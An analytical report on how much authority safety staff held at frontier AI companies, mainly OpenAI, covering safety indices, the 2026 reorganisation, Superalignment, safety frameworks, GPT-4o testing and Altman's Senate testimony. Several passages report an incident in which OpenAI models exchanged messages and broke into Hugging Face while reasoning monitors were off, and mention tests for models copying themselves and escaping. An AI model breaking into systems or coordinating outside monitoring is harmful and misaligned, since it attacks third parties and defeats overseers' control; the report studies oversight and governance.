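The index's comments contain its most useful findings for judging authority. It recommends that OpenAI remove its leadership's ability to override the Safety Advisory Group. Removing the override would strengthen the group less than it seems, though, if the chief executive still chose its members every year. At Google DeepMind, it was unclear which internal body could halt a deployment independently of executives. At xAI, the reviewers saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

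Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. Mistral, a French company that came last, complained that the method penalises models whose weights anyone can download. Strict reviewers would probably lower everyone's grades without changing the order much, so the ranking is more reliable than the grades themselves. Anthropic came first in both assessments, but the two results are not independent, because the institute took its safety-framework indicators from SaferAI and used some of SaferAI's evidence.

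Neither exercise could show what happens when a tester objects to a launch. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that documented commitments may not reflect practice, and the Future of Life Institute had to assume that companies' official reports were true. In the institute's survey, Google DeepMind said it had fully implemented its framework, and Anthropic and Meta said they had substantially done so. OpenAI, which had the second-best grade for its framework, chose "implementation in progress". These differences may reflect the companies' candour as much as their conduct. Insiders can struggle to tell too; a former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that safety procedures were so siloed that "I could never really tell what we had promised".

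Outsiders would learn more from a list of the delays that safety staff requested and the outcome of each request. People inside the company could compile one. OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine its alignment work, safeguards and monitoring from within. The protocols include discussions with employees. If the assessors ask about overruled warnings and can publish the answers, their reports could be better evidence than any score for a document.

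### OpenAI's reorganisation of July 2026

In July 2026 Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, whose title changed from vice president of research to vice president of research and safety. Heidecke, head of safety systems since 2024, was leaving, and Saachi Jain replaced him on an interim basis, reporting to Glaese. Maxwell Zeff, who saw the memo, first reported the changes in WIRED. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

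The following month the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. OpenAI denied this in a statement printed in Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), saying it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. Engadget apologised for its original story and wrote that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report by 18 August, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

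In both accounts, different senior people are responsible for different dangers, and Scandinaro's old job either no longer exists or has passed to someone else. The accounts disagree about whether the senior people still form a team. That matters less for judging authority than whether somebody combines their findings and can press a warning about the model as a whole. OpenAI's statement implies that Jain does this. The Next Web, writing before the denial, concluded that no single team had a full view of the dangers any longer.

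The safety departures at OpenAI that summer are weak evidence of a retreat from safety in particular, because many other executives left too. Heidecke, Agarwal, the ethics lead Chloé Bakalar and Joshua Achiam, who had led the mission alignment team, all left, but so did the chief revenue officer, a former chief operating officer and Altman's second-in-command, who left for health reasons. In Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*, one source said people saw the exits as an overdue clearing-out of underperforming leaders before the company sold shares to the public. Leadership changes also began before federal pressure receded. Palazzolo's *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman* reported that OpenAI reassigned the Preparedness team's founding head, Aleksander Mądry, in 2024.

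On the other indicators, the evidence is thin or mixed. The Safety Advisory Group's formal role stayed the same, because OpenAI had not revised the Preparedness Framework since April 2025. Nobody appears to have lost a job when the preparedness work changed hands. OpenAI was still publishing bad news, and disclosed in the week of the reorganisation that its new model, GPT-5.6, showed concerning kinds of misaligned behaviour. The evidence on testing time is more worrying, since Chen told staff in the memo that release cycles "have come down greatly". In August OpenAI slowed the development of a model with dangerous hacking abilities, but it did not say who made that decision. Safety had clearly lost its separate line of management and several experienced leaders, but it is unclear from the public evidence whether safety staff had less say over launches in August than in June.

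### Inside research or apart from it

Chen argued that the reorganisation would give safety staff an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches. According to the memo, coordination on safety had become harder than ever as models arrived faster. The argument has some merit, because a team that sees a model only at the end of development can do little except recommend a delay, while one that works with the model's builders can change how they train it, which is less disruptive for everyone. The Next Web adds that a central risk team can become a place where colleagues file warnings and forget them.

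One argument for a safety team's independence is that a vice president responsible for both research progress and safety can settle conflicts between the two before the chief executive or the board hears of them. Testers may also hesitate to delay a project run by the person who decides their promotion. Stelling and colleagues note that other high-risk industries use independent oversight to stop commercial pressure from overriding safety.

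The choice between embedding safety staff in research teams and keeping them independent depends partly on how warnings usually fail. Safety staff should sit closer to the research if they learn of problems too late or don't understand them, but they need independence if they understand the problems and managers overrule them. Not For Private Gain's account of the Hugging Face incident includes signs of both problems. Staff noticed the models exchanging messages in May but missed the significance, and the monitors that read models' reasoning were not running on the tests. These look like failures of attention that embedding might prevent. But one employee admitted that related incidents "have been happening for a while", which suggests that people knew of a problem and nobody with enough authority made the company fix it.

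A company could place testers inside research teams and also give a separate risk officer the job of checking that someone acts on what the testers find. Of the twelve companies Stelling and colleagues scored, only Anthropic had described such an officer's role in detail.

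## Did safety staff gain influence in 2023 and 2024?

Safety staff at the leading AI companies gained a good deal of formal influence in 2023 and 2024. OpenAI promised one team a fifth of its computing power, three companies published rules for holding back dangerous models, and OpenAI's board set up a committee that could delay a launch. But OpenAI apparently never delivered the computing power. By the end of October 2024 it had also closed two safety teams and, by one former researcher's count, lost nearly half of its staff working on long-term safety. Most of the public evidence concerns OpenAI, whose disputes reached the press and later a courtroom. This is weak evidence of what happened inside Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

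### The promise of computing power

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team with four years to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. Developers at the time relied on people to judge their models' answers. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the two leaders warned that this would stop working once the models were much smarter than their supervisors. They planned to build an automated alignment researcher, roughly as good as a human one, and run it on a very large scale. OpenAI promised them 20% of the computing power it had secured by the time of the announcement.

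OpenAI's promise was ambiguous. One person familiar with the team told Kahn (*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, 2024) that nobody had explained whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little at first and most of it in the fourth year. If OpenAI had secured 100 chips by July 2023, the team would have had 20 of them throughout on the most generous reading, but only five at 5% a year. OpenAI also expected other teams to contribute to the research, so it could have counted their computing power towards the 20%.

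Kahn's half-dozen sources agreed that the team never got close to 20%. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra chips between budgets. The sources said executives routinely turned down Superalignment's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. The sources were anonymous, some of them because they feared losing equity under exit agreements that barred criticism of the company, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn. But after resigning in May 2024, Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power.

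The sources disagreed about when the team's chip shortage began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever joined an attempt to remove Altman as chief executive. If they are right, the leadership conflict explains much of the shortage, since Sutskever was the only team member with enough influence to win an argument about chips. Another source said the team had been short of chips from the beginning, which would mean the pledge never gave it much priority.

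The pledge is therefore weak evidence that safety staff gained resources. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, when it arguably still had three years to keep its promise. Still, about 25 people worked on the team at the end, and in December 2023 it published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. The team may also have had more computing power than OpenAI's alignment researchers had before the pledge, but this can't be checked because no earlier figure is public.

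### The first safety frameworks

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three link dangerous abilities to required safeguards. This could help a tester in an argument with a product manager, because the tester can point out that a model has reached a threshold the company set, rather than having to persuade the manager that the model is dangerous.

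Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), staff rated each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and the model's ability to act on its own. OpenAI would release a model only if every rating was medium or below with safeguards in place, and would continue developing it only if every such rating was high or below.

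The framework also had the Preparedness team, which ran the tests, send a monthly report directly to the Safety Advisory Group, the company's leaders and the board. In an emergency, the team could ask the group for an urgent review. These provisions gave the team more access, but the chief executive still made the final decision, as in the 2025 version. OpenAI also told the advisory group to recommend safeguards that disrupted the company's work as little as possible, and to treat a pause as a last resort.

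OpenAI presented the framework as one way of meeting its July 2023 commitments to the White House. This is some of the best evidence from the period that government pressure gave safety staff a formal role. But the idea may predate that pressure. In *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo says that by 2022 there was already a plan to get companies to say how they would respond to dangerous abilities, and then use those commitments as a template for laws. On his account, safety staff were working toward regulation before it could have increased their influence.

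Governments did help to spread the frameworks. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the UK and South Korea announced that 16 companies had agreed to publish one before the next summit, in France in February 2025. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) commits them not to develop or deploy a model if they cannot keep its risks below their own thresholds. The companies also promised to assign responsibility for this work and to give it "sufficient resources".

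The Seoul commitments were voluntary, and companies had not always kept such promises. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four developers had agreed to open their models to testing before release. In April 2024, Politico reported that three of them had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute that access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. But many companies did publish frameworks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a 2024 paper by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found only three developers with detailed commitments of this kind. A later version lists 12 companies, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI.

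Because of international pressure, safety staff at several companies probably had a new document to write and new tests to run. Whether they also gained authority depended on who could overrule them.

### The board against the chief executive

At OpenAI, only the board could overrule Altman, the chief executive. On 17 November 2023, 18 days after President Biden signed his executive order on AI, four of the six directors fired him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter calling for his return, and he was back within five days. Three of the four directors who had fired him (Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Sutskever) left the board.

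The directors were not trying to stop a dangerous model, according to most of the people involved. In testimony for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, reported by Fortune (2026), Toner said that there was no single cause and described a pattern of behaviour related to Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight. Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He sent the 52-page memo only to the independent directors, according to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*. Murati complained that Altman told different people opposite things, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

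Safety research played some part in the conflict. Altman rebuked Toner for a paper, published in October 2023, that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. She said in 2024 that he responded by lying to other directors to push her off the board, according to Fortune (2024). OpenAI, quoted in Slashdot's *Why Sam Altman Was Booted From OpenAI, According To New Testimony*, said that an independent review had examined these accusations and unanimously backed Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. Sutskever conceded that he had relied partly on secondhand accounts, and he signed the letter asking for Altman's return.

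Safety staff at OpenAI came out of the board crisis weaker. Kokotajlo told Goldman that the removal of three directors focused on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) "sealed the deal" for him. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AGI policy at OpenAI, testified in 2026 that she had worried about the new directors' lack of comparable safety experience, according to the Piedmont Exedra. Sutskever never returned to work. The Preparedness Framework, published a month after Altman's return, confirmed that the board could reverse his decisions. But the board had just tried to use its much greater power to fire him, and almost the whole company had sided against it.

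### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board created a Safety and Security Committee on 28 May 2024, eleven days after Leike publicly criticised the company's safety culture. Four directors, including Altman, led it. Its other members included three senior safety staff, the heads of Preparedness, safety systems and alignment science (OpenAI, 2024), but the committee could only make recommendations.

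In September the committee became more powerful and more independent. Morris (2024) reported in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* that Altman had left it. Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor who had joined the board in August, became its chair, and the committee gained the authority to delay a release until the company dealt with safety concerns. The committee had already reviewed the test results for o1, a new model that reasoned at length before answering. Kolter later testified that the committee had twice formally requested the delay of a model, which suggests that this authority was more than a formality.

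However, the new committee consisted entirely of directors and no longer included any of the safety staff who had sat on it in May. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) said that company leaders would brief the committee on test results and that representatives of the safety teams would have "regular engagement" with it. A safety researcher might still have struggled to get a warning to the committee if their managers disagreed with it.

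Formal authority over launches grew between 2023 and 2024, but most of the increase went to directors. Safety staff began sending regular reports to the board and gained written thresholds to cite. They did not gain the power to stop a release themselves.

### The launch of GPT-4o

OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework was GPT-4o, released on 13 May 2024. The Washington Post, in an article reprinted in the Sun Journal, gave one of the few detailed public accounts from this period of a safety team working to a launch date. Three people familiar with the matter said some safety staff felt pressured to rush the tests to meet the date set by OpenAI's leaders. Before testing began, the company had invited employees to a party celebrating the model. The testers then squeezed their evaluations into a single week, despite complaints from employees.

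A representative of the Preparedness team gave a more favourable account, saying that a week had been enough to finish the tests and that top executives fully supported the team. In April, seeing that time would be short, he had agreed with Murati and other leaders that OpenAI would launch an earlier, already tested version of the model if the tests found anything alarming. The team rehearsed the process for weeks and spent hundreds of thousands of dollars to have human evaluators ready in different cities. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group that the group would have little time to study the results. He still admitted that this was not the best way to do it, and said that the team had resolved not to do it again.

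Under a fallback plan that executives had agreed to in advance, the testers could have changed which version OpenAI released, but they could not delay the release simply because they wanted more time. According to a spokesperson, OpenAI also held back some of the model's multimedia features at first to continue its safety work, so safety concerns did affect what customers received. Many employees had expected the model to pass its tests, so this launch tested the team's authority less than the launch of a clearly dangerous model would have.

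The White House commitments and the reporting duty in Biden's order were both in force at the time of the launch, but neither required a minimum period of testing. A week later, on the day of the Seoul commitments, OpenAI (2024) said it would need to add time for safety testing before major launches. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its testing from months to days, which suggests that any extra time testers got did not last long.

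Observed decisions give only weak evidence that safety staff gained influence. Executives repeatedly refused researchers' requests for chips and kept to a launch date that testers found difficult. There is no comparable public example of safety staff at OpenAI forcing executives to postpone a release in 2023 or 2024, although such a case could easily have stayed private.

### Departures and closed teams

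Sutskever's departure became public the day after the GPT-4o launch, and Leike resigned the same week. On 17 May, Leike wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team and moved the remaining members to other teams. Fortune (2024), citing Bloomberg, reported that the company would integrate the work into its broader research.

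Altman and Brockman replied that OpenAI needed rigorous testing and a tight feedback loop. Kahn read this as putting much more emphasis on testing models under development and less on theoretical work on making future models safe. If so, alignment researchers might have lost standing while staff who test for dangerous capabilities gained it. That would be consistent with a company preparing for rules about testing.

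OpenAI's reassignment of its head of testing makes that reading less convincing. In July, two months after Aleksander Mądry joined the safety committee, the company moved him from the Preparedness team, which he had set up, to research on reasoning. It told staff that he would have a "bigger role within the research organization", but a person who saw the announcement told The Information that the new job did not seem nearly as prominent as the old one. Reasoning was central to OpenAI's next models, so executives may have moved Mądry because they valued him as a researcher, but the testing team still lost its founder.

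By Kokotajlo's count, the number of OpenAI staff working on AGI safety had nearly halved by August, a larger drop than ordinary turnover explains. Those who left included John Schulman, a co-founder and the head of alignment science, and the researchers Collin Burns and Jeffrey Wu. Kokotajlo said that there was no coordinated walkout and that people were "individually giving up", though he could not speak to everyone's reasons. Some of his friends who stayed had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects. Leike and Schulman both joined Anthropic, a rival company.

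Kokotajlo also told Goldman that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had increasing influence over what researchers could publish about the risks of AGI. If he was right, the prospect of regulation may have given more influence to the staff who dealt with governments and less to researchers. OpenAI said it was proud of its safety record and welcomed rigorous debate. Kokotajlo had resigned in protest and was publicly criticising the company over its opposition to SB 1047, so his account needs support from people less critical of the company.

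Miles Brundage led the AGI Readiness team, which advised OpenAI on how prepared the company and the world were for more capable AI. On 23 October he announced that he was leaving and OpenAI would distribute the team among other groups. Its economists would move to the chief economist, and some projects would go to a new team called Mission Alignment. *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* describes the limits on his publishing more mildly than Fortune did. Brundage considered some limits reasonable and had helped write the company's publication policies, but he wrote that the limits had become too much for him. He also wanted to be independent of the industry, and he felt he had already given the executives and the board much of the advice he had to offer.

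Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier company was ready for AGI, and that OpenAI's leaders would probably not dispute this. He also praised recent additions to the board and encouraged people to work on safety at the company. His departure is therefore weak evidence that executives had stopped listening to him.

The end of Brundage's team is better evidence that safety staff lost influence, because some of its work no longer had an obvious place in the company. Campbell, who was on the team, saw no opening elsewhere at OpenAI for the work she wanted to do, and left, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). The team had also had some influence. By Brundage's account, the groups he led had started OpenAI's programme of outside testing and driven its first several system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models.

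### The order of events

If the threat of regulation had been the main influence on safety staff's standing, OpenAI's safety staff should have become more influential in the first eight months of 2024, while SB 1047 was moving through the California legislature.

| Date | Government pressure | Safety staff, at OpenAI unless stated |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Companies make voluntary commitments to the White House | Superalignment starts, with a promise of 20% of computing power |
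| September to December 2023 | Biden signs Executive Order 14110; governments meet at Bletchley Park | Anthropic publishes its framework; the board fires Altman and he returns; OpenAI publishes its framework |
| February to May 2024 | SB 1047 is introduced and passes the state Senate; companies sign the Seoul commitments | Testers rush to meet the GPT-4o launch date; Sutskever and Leike leave; Superalignment ends; Google DeepMind publishes its framework; an advisory safety committee starts |
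| July and August 2024 | SB 1047 passes the legislature; OpenAI and Anthropic agree to testing by the US AI Safety Institute | Mądry changes jobs; Kokotajlo counts about 16 safety staff left out of 30 |
| September and October 2024 | Governor Newsom vetoes SB 1047 | The safety committee gains the power to delay releases; AGI Readiness ends |

OpenAI's largest losses of safety staff came before Trump's victory and the federal retreat that followed, so they can't have been a response to either. Superalignment ended four days before the California Senate passed the bill on 21 May, the day of the Seoul commitments. Most of the departures in Kokotajlo's count took place before the legislature's final vote in August. AGI Readiness ended after the veto, but two weeks before the presidential election. Meta also broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023, when federal pressure was growing.

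The timing doesn't rule out every version of the hypothesis. OpenAI's executives may have expected SB 1047 to fail, in which case they never found the threat very credible. The bill would also have rewarded a company for testing its models and documenting its safeguards, but would have done little for a team working on how to control superintelligence years in the future. A company preparing for the bill could reasonably have closed Superalignment and expanded Preparedness. However, there is little public sign that OpenAI's Preparedness team gained influence in the summer of 2024, and the team lost its leader.

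Another reply is that regulatory pressure slowed a decline in safety teams' influence that had other causes. The formal structures survived. In February 2025, less than three weeks after Trump revoked Biden's order, OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) still listed the Preparedness team, the Safety Advisory Group and the board committee with its power to delay releases. OpenAI published that update for the Paris summit, and on the day of the Seoul commitments it had promised more testing time. Government deadlines clearly prompted the company to explain its safety work publicly, and this may have made the structures more embarrassing to abolish.

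It is harder to show that this pressure protected safety staff's influence over decisions. OpenAI's board created its safety committee a week after the Seoul summit, but also less than two weeks after Leike's resignation embarrassed the company, and either could have been the reason. Nobody can know what OpenAI would have done in 2024 without SB 1047 or the summits. It might have closed Superalignment sooner or tested GPT-4o for three days instead of seven.

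Brundage, who had advised both the executives and the board, wrote in October 2024 that much of the decision-making in frontier AI was "not determined by regulation, but rather up to the people at the company". He wanted more regulation, so he had some reason to stress how little there was. But he was describing the end of the period when binding US rules had seemed most likely, and his description fits events at OpenAI, where safety staff seem to have lost more influence through a fight over who ran the company than they gained from the prospect of a law.

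## What do Sam Altman's Senate testimonies show?

OpenAI's public position on regulation is much easier to trace than its safety staff's influence, because Sam Altman has explained it to the Senate twice. On 16 May 2023, he proposed a government agency that would license the most powerful AI models. On 8 May 2025, he said that a heavy-handed government approval process would be "disastrous". His position changed, but by less than these two answers suggest, and the change is weak evidence about who had power inside the company.

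### May 2023: licences, tests and audits

The Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law held the first hearing. Its chairman, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, opened by playing a clone of his voice reading a speech that ChatGPT had written. He said that Congress had failed to act in time on social media and now had an obligation to do better on AI. The hearing's title included the phrase "Rules for Artificial Intelligence", and most of the senators wanted to know which rules to write rather than whether rules were needed.

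Altman raised the idea of licensing himself, before anyone had asked him a question. According to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), his opening statement suggested "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for models above a threshold of capabilities. Later John Kennedy, a Republican, asked the witnesses what they would do if they were king or queen for a day. Altman had three proposals:

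1. A new agency would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away.
2. A model would have to pass specific safety tests before release. One might check whether it could copy itself and escape "into the wild".
3. Independent experts would audit whether the model met the standards.

Under these rules, a failed test would have stopped a launch even if the chief executive wanted to go ahead. They would probably have given safety testers more power than any US law passed since has given them.

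But Altman limited the proposal, telling Senator Mazie Hirono that licensing was "not for what these models are capable of today" but for models closer to artificial general intelligence. So OpenAI might not have needed a licence for GPT-4, its best model at the time. He also wanted lighter rules for start-ups and open-source developers. When Senator Peter Welch asked about the dangers of a new agency, Altman first answered that it could slow American companies and let China move ahead.

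Altman also risked little by proposing a strict regulator if he doubted that Congress would create one. Fortune (2023) reported no immediate sign that Congress would write sweeping new AI rules.

Still, Altman wasn't simply agreeing with the senators. When Lindsey Graham pressed all three witnesses to support a new agency, Christina Montgomery of IBM said she didn't think one was necessary, while Altman said OpenAI would be "enthusiastic" about it. He also disagreed with calls for a six-month pause in training more powerful models, saying that audits and safety standards were what mattered.

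### May 2025: the race with China

The second hearing, in 2025, was held by the Commerce Committee and titled "Winning the AI Race". Its Republican chairman, Ted Cruz, praised the light regulation of the early internet and attacked both Biden's executive order and European rules. Altman's fellow witnesses ran companies that sold chips, computing power and software. The panel had no critic like Gary Marcus, the scientist who sat beside Altman in 2023 and warned the senators against trusting AI companies.

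Altman's written statement, *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025), is mostly about data centres, energy and American leadership. He predicts that artificial general intelligence will arrive during Trump's term and says its full potential "won't be realized unless it's safe". The statement briefly describes OpenAI's own safety testing and transparency but proposes no safety rules.

In *Transcript*, a lightly edited record of the hearing, Lima-Strong (2025) noted that Altman's posture had shifted since 2023. The clearest sign came when Cruz asked how harmful it would be to follow Europe and create "a heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI". Altman replied, "I think that would be disastrous." When explaining why, he talked about rules that might restrict training data, infrastructure construction or the products companies could offer. He didn't discuss tests for dangerous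 abilities, which were central to his 2023 proposal.

Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, asked whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for technical standards, needed to set standards for AI. "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful," Altman said. The other three witnesses, executives from AMD, CoreWeave and Microsoft, all said yes.

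However, Cantwell seems to have meant a different kind of standard from the ones Altman proposed in 2023. She compared it to the shared protocols that let computers exchange web pages, and argued that it would help the industry move faster. A company could think such standards unnecessary and still want the government to test whether a model can help make a biological weapon. Altman's answer to Cantwell is therefore weaker evidence of a reversal than his answer to Cruz.

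### Did he reverse himself?

On most subjects that came up at both hearings, Altman moved from mandatory rules towards voluntary ones:

| Subject | May 2023 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Government approval of models | An agency should license the most powerful models | "Heavy-handed" prior approval would be "disastrous" |
| Standards | Models should have to pass safety tests before release | Industry should work out standards, which a government body could then adopt |
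| Outside checks | "I would require independent audits" | External testing is "an important part of our process today" |
| Regulation in general | It "will be critical" | "Some policy is good", but it could easily go too far |
| China | Regulation could help China to make faster progress | The American lead is "not a huge amount of time" |

Altman's defenders could reply that Cruz had asked a loaded question. Someone can favour licences for a few very powerful models and still oppose heavy-handed approval of AI in general. Altman had made almost exactly this distinction in 2023, but he didn't make it in his answer to Cruz, although one sentence would have been enough.

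Soon afterwards, Brian Schatz, a Democrat, said nobody on his side was proposing European-style approval and asked Altman whether self-regulation was sufficient. Altman said it wasn't, but added that "as I've learned more about how the world works" he had become more afraid that policy could go too far. By his own account, he had changed his mind about the balance of risks. He did reverse his position on licensing, the boldest of his 2023 proposals.

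 That leaves the reason for it.

OpenAI had resisted a binding rule even before Trump's election, the obvious explanation for the change in Altman's testimony. In August 2024, it opposed California's SB 1047, which would have required audits and banned the release of unreasonably dangerous models. OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government, which was consistent with Altman's 2023 request for a federal agency. But if OpenAI had badly wanted mandatory tests, it could have accepted California's while it waited for Congress. The simplest reading is that OpenAI liked the general idea of strict regulation more than a bill that was close to becoming law.

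OpenAI's position on state laws hardened in 2025. At the May hearing, Altman said it would be "quite bad" if every state regulated AI differently, and asked for one light federal framework. In August, while California's legislature was considering SB 53, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, sent Governor Newsom a letter titled *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (2025). He asked the state to let companies comply with state law by following federal or international frameworks. OpenAI also warned against creating a "CEQA for AI innovation", a reference to a California environmental law that had made housing much harder to build.

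OpenAI's attitude to European rules was less consistent. Altman told the Commerce Committee that his staff had a running joke about new products being "not available in the EU", because models had to go through a long process before release there. Three months later, the company cited compliance with international frameworks as a reason for California to require less of it. The two positions are compatible if OpenAI mainly wanted as few separate sets of rules as possible.

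### The turn of August and September 2026

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, an AI law the company had opposed a year earlier. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face the month before, and the law's disclosure rules had not covered the incident. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* that no other major AI laboratory had yet called for changes to the law.

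OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models for potential serious incidents during training and testing, not just after release, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout a model's development. But its definition of a serious incident was narrow. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes a statement in which the term covers conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That definition fits the Hugging Face break-in well, but a model that deceived its own testers without attacking anyone else would apparently not count.

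Even so, the amendment could help safety staff. OpenAI's monitors had not been running on the tests that led to the break-in. If the law required monitoring, a researcher who found it switched off could tell a manager that the company was breaking the law, which is a stronger argument than saying it was taking a risk.

In September OpenAI went further and backed four California bills, including one on independent safety assessments and one on standards for auditors, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*. It also asked Congress for mandatory national rules. On 15 September, Lehane told lawmakers in Washington that the company supported parts of the FRONTIER Act, including its requirement for independent audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* described this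 as the first time OpenAI had supported a federal mandate for outside assessment. Altman had asked for mandatory audits in 2023, but not as part of a bill.

OpenAI had thus returned to one of Altman's three original proposals, but not clearly to the most demanding one. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a dangerous model, which comes closer to a licence that the government can withdraw. OpenAI's support for the audits doesn't imply support for that power.

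It is hard to say how much of this was conviction. In 2025 Lehane had supported the goal behind a federal moratorium on state AI laws, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had personally given tens of millions of dollars to a political group that opposed such laws. Forlini (2026), in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*, called the company's new interest in shaping state laws an abrupt departure. By the summer of 2026 OpenAI had to answer for a serious accident, some of its employees were pressing for a change, and more regulation looked likely whatever the company said. A company in that situation may support a bill to influence its wording or because of what it has learned from an accident, and OpenAI could have had both motives.

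### What this says about safety staff

Testimony shows which position a company finds useful to take in public, before a particular committee at a particular time. That position matters because a chief executive who has asked for mandatory audits will find it embarrassing to oppose them later. But testimony does not show what the company's lobbyists ask for in private, and it seldom shows whose advice the chief executive follows.

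OpenAI's public position and its treatment of safety staff don't seem to have changed at the same time. Altman told the Senate in 2023 that the company had spent more than six months evaluating GPT-4 before releasing it. A year later, its testers had one week to test GPT-4o. The comparison exaggerates the decline, since GPT-4 was a bigger advance on earlier models and the six months included work on improving its behaviour. Still, the rushed tests came a year before Altman's "disastrous" answer, so anyone who judged the testers' influence by his speeches would have noticed the problem late.

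The hearings produced a little evidence about internal procedures. In 2025 Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told senators that Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint deployment safety board that decided whether a model was safe to release. Like a safety framework, his testimony identifies a body with formal authority but doesn't show how often it had refused to approve a release.

Internal records could connect the public position to influence inside the company. Drafts of the testimony would show whether safety researchers proposed the licensing plan, and whether policy staff or executives dropped it by 2025. Minutes of launch meetings would be stronger evidence, particularly if they recorded an executive granting more testing time because a regulator might later ask about it. If regulation mattered, such decisions should have become less common between 2023 and early 2025, then more common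 by late 2026. Budgets for testing and computing power should have followed the same pattern, and ideally would be compared with those of a company whose public position stayed the same.

Some of this could come out in court, as the evidence about OpenAI's board committee did. Senators could also ask Altman for it under oath, which is how he testified in 2023.

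## What changed after the US revoked its AI safety order in 2025?

When President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, he ended one legal duty for AI developers, to tell the Commerce Department about very large training runs and the results of safety tests on the resulting models. Over the next fourteen months, the leading companies talked less about safety in Washington. OpenAI reportedly cut its testing times, released a model without a safety report and closed another safety-related team. But the order had never required long tests, public reports or safety teams, so its revocation could have contributed to these changes only by altering what executives expected the government to do next.

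### What the companies asked for in March 2025

Trump's replacement order called for an AI Action Plan, and the White House invited comments on it by 15 March. Companies could easily infer which proposals the administration would welcome. It said it wanted to prevent "unnecessarily burdensome requirements", and in February Vice President Vance had told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025) described the government as moving from a risk-averse approach to "full-throttle acceleration".

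Of the four companies below, OpenAI moved furthest from its earlier position and Anthropic moved least.

| Company | Position in 2023 or early 2024 | Request in March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Licences, mandatory tests and independent audits for the most powerful models | Voluntary cooperation with the government, and relief from state laws on frontier models |
| Anthropic | A testing and auditing regime for powerful models | More government testing now, and mandatory tests if evidence shows critical national security risks |
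| Google | AI is "too important not to regulate" | Voluntary federal evaluations, and a federal law overriding state laws on frontier models |
| Meta | Standard tests and risk thresholds, developed with the government | No restrictions on open models, and fewer state rules |

Lehane (2025), writing for OpenAI, proposed that companies share information about risks with the government on a "purely voluntary and optional basis", perhaps through a redesigned AI Safety Institute. Companies that took part would get protection from liability and from state laws like SB 1047. The licensing plan that Altman described to the Senate in 2023 would have barred a company from releasing a model that failed its tests. Lehane's plan would have allowed the release, though the company might have had to give up the legal protections.

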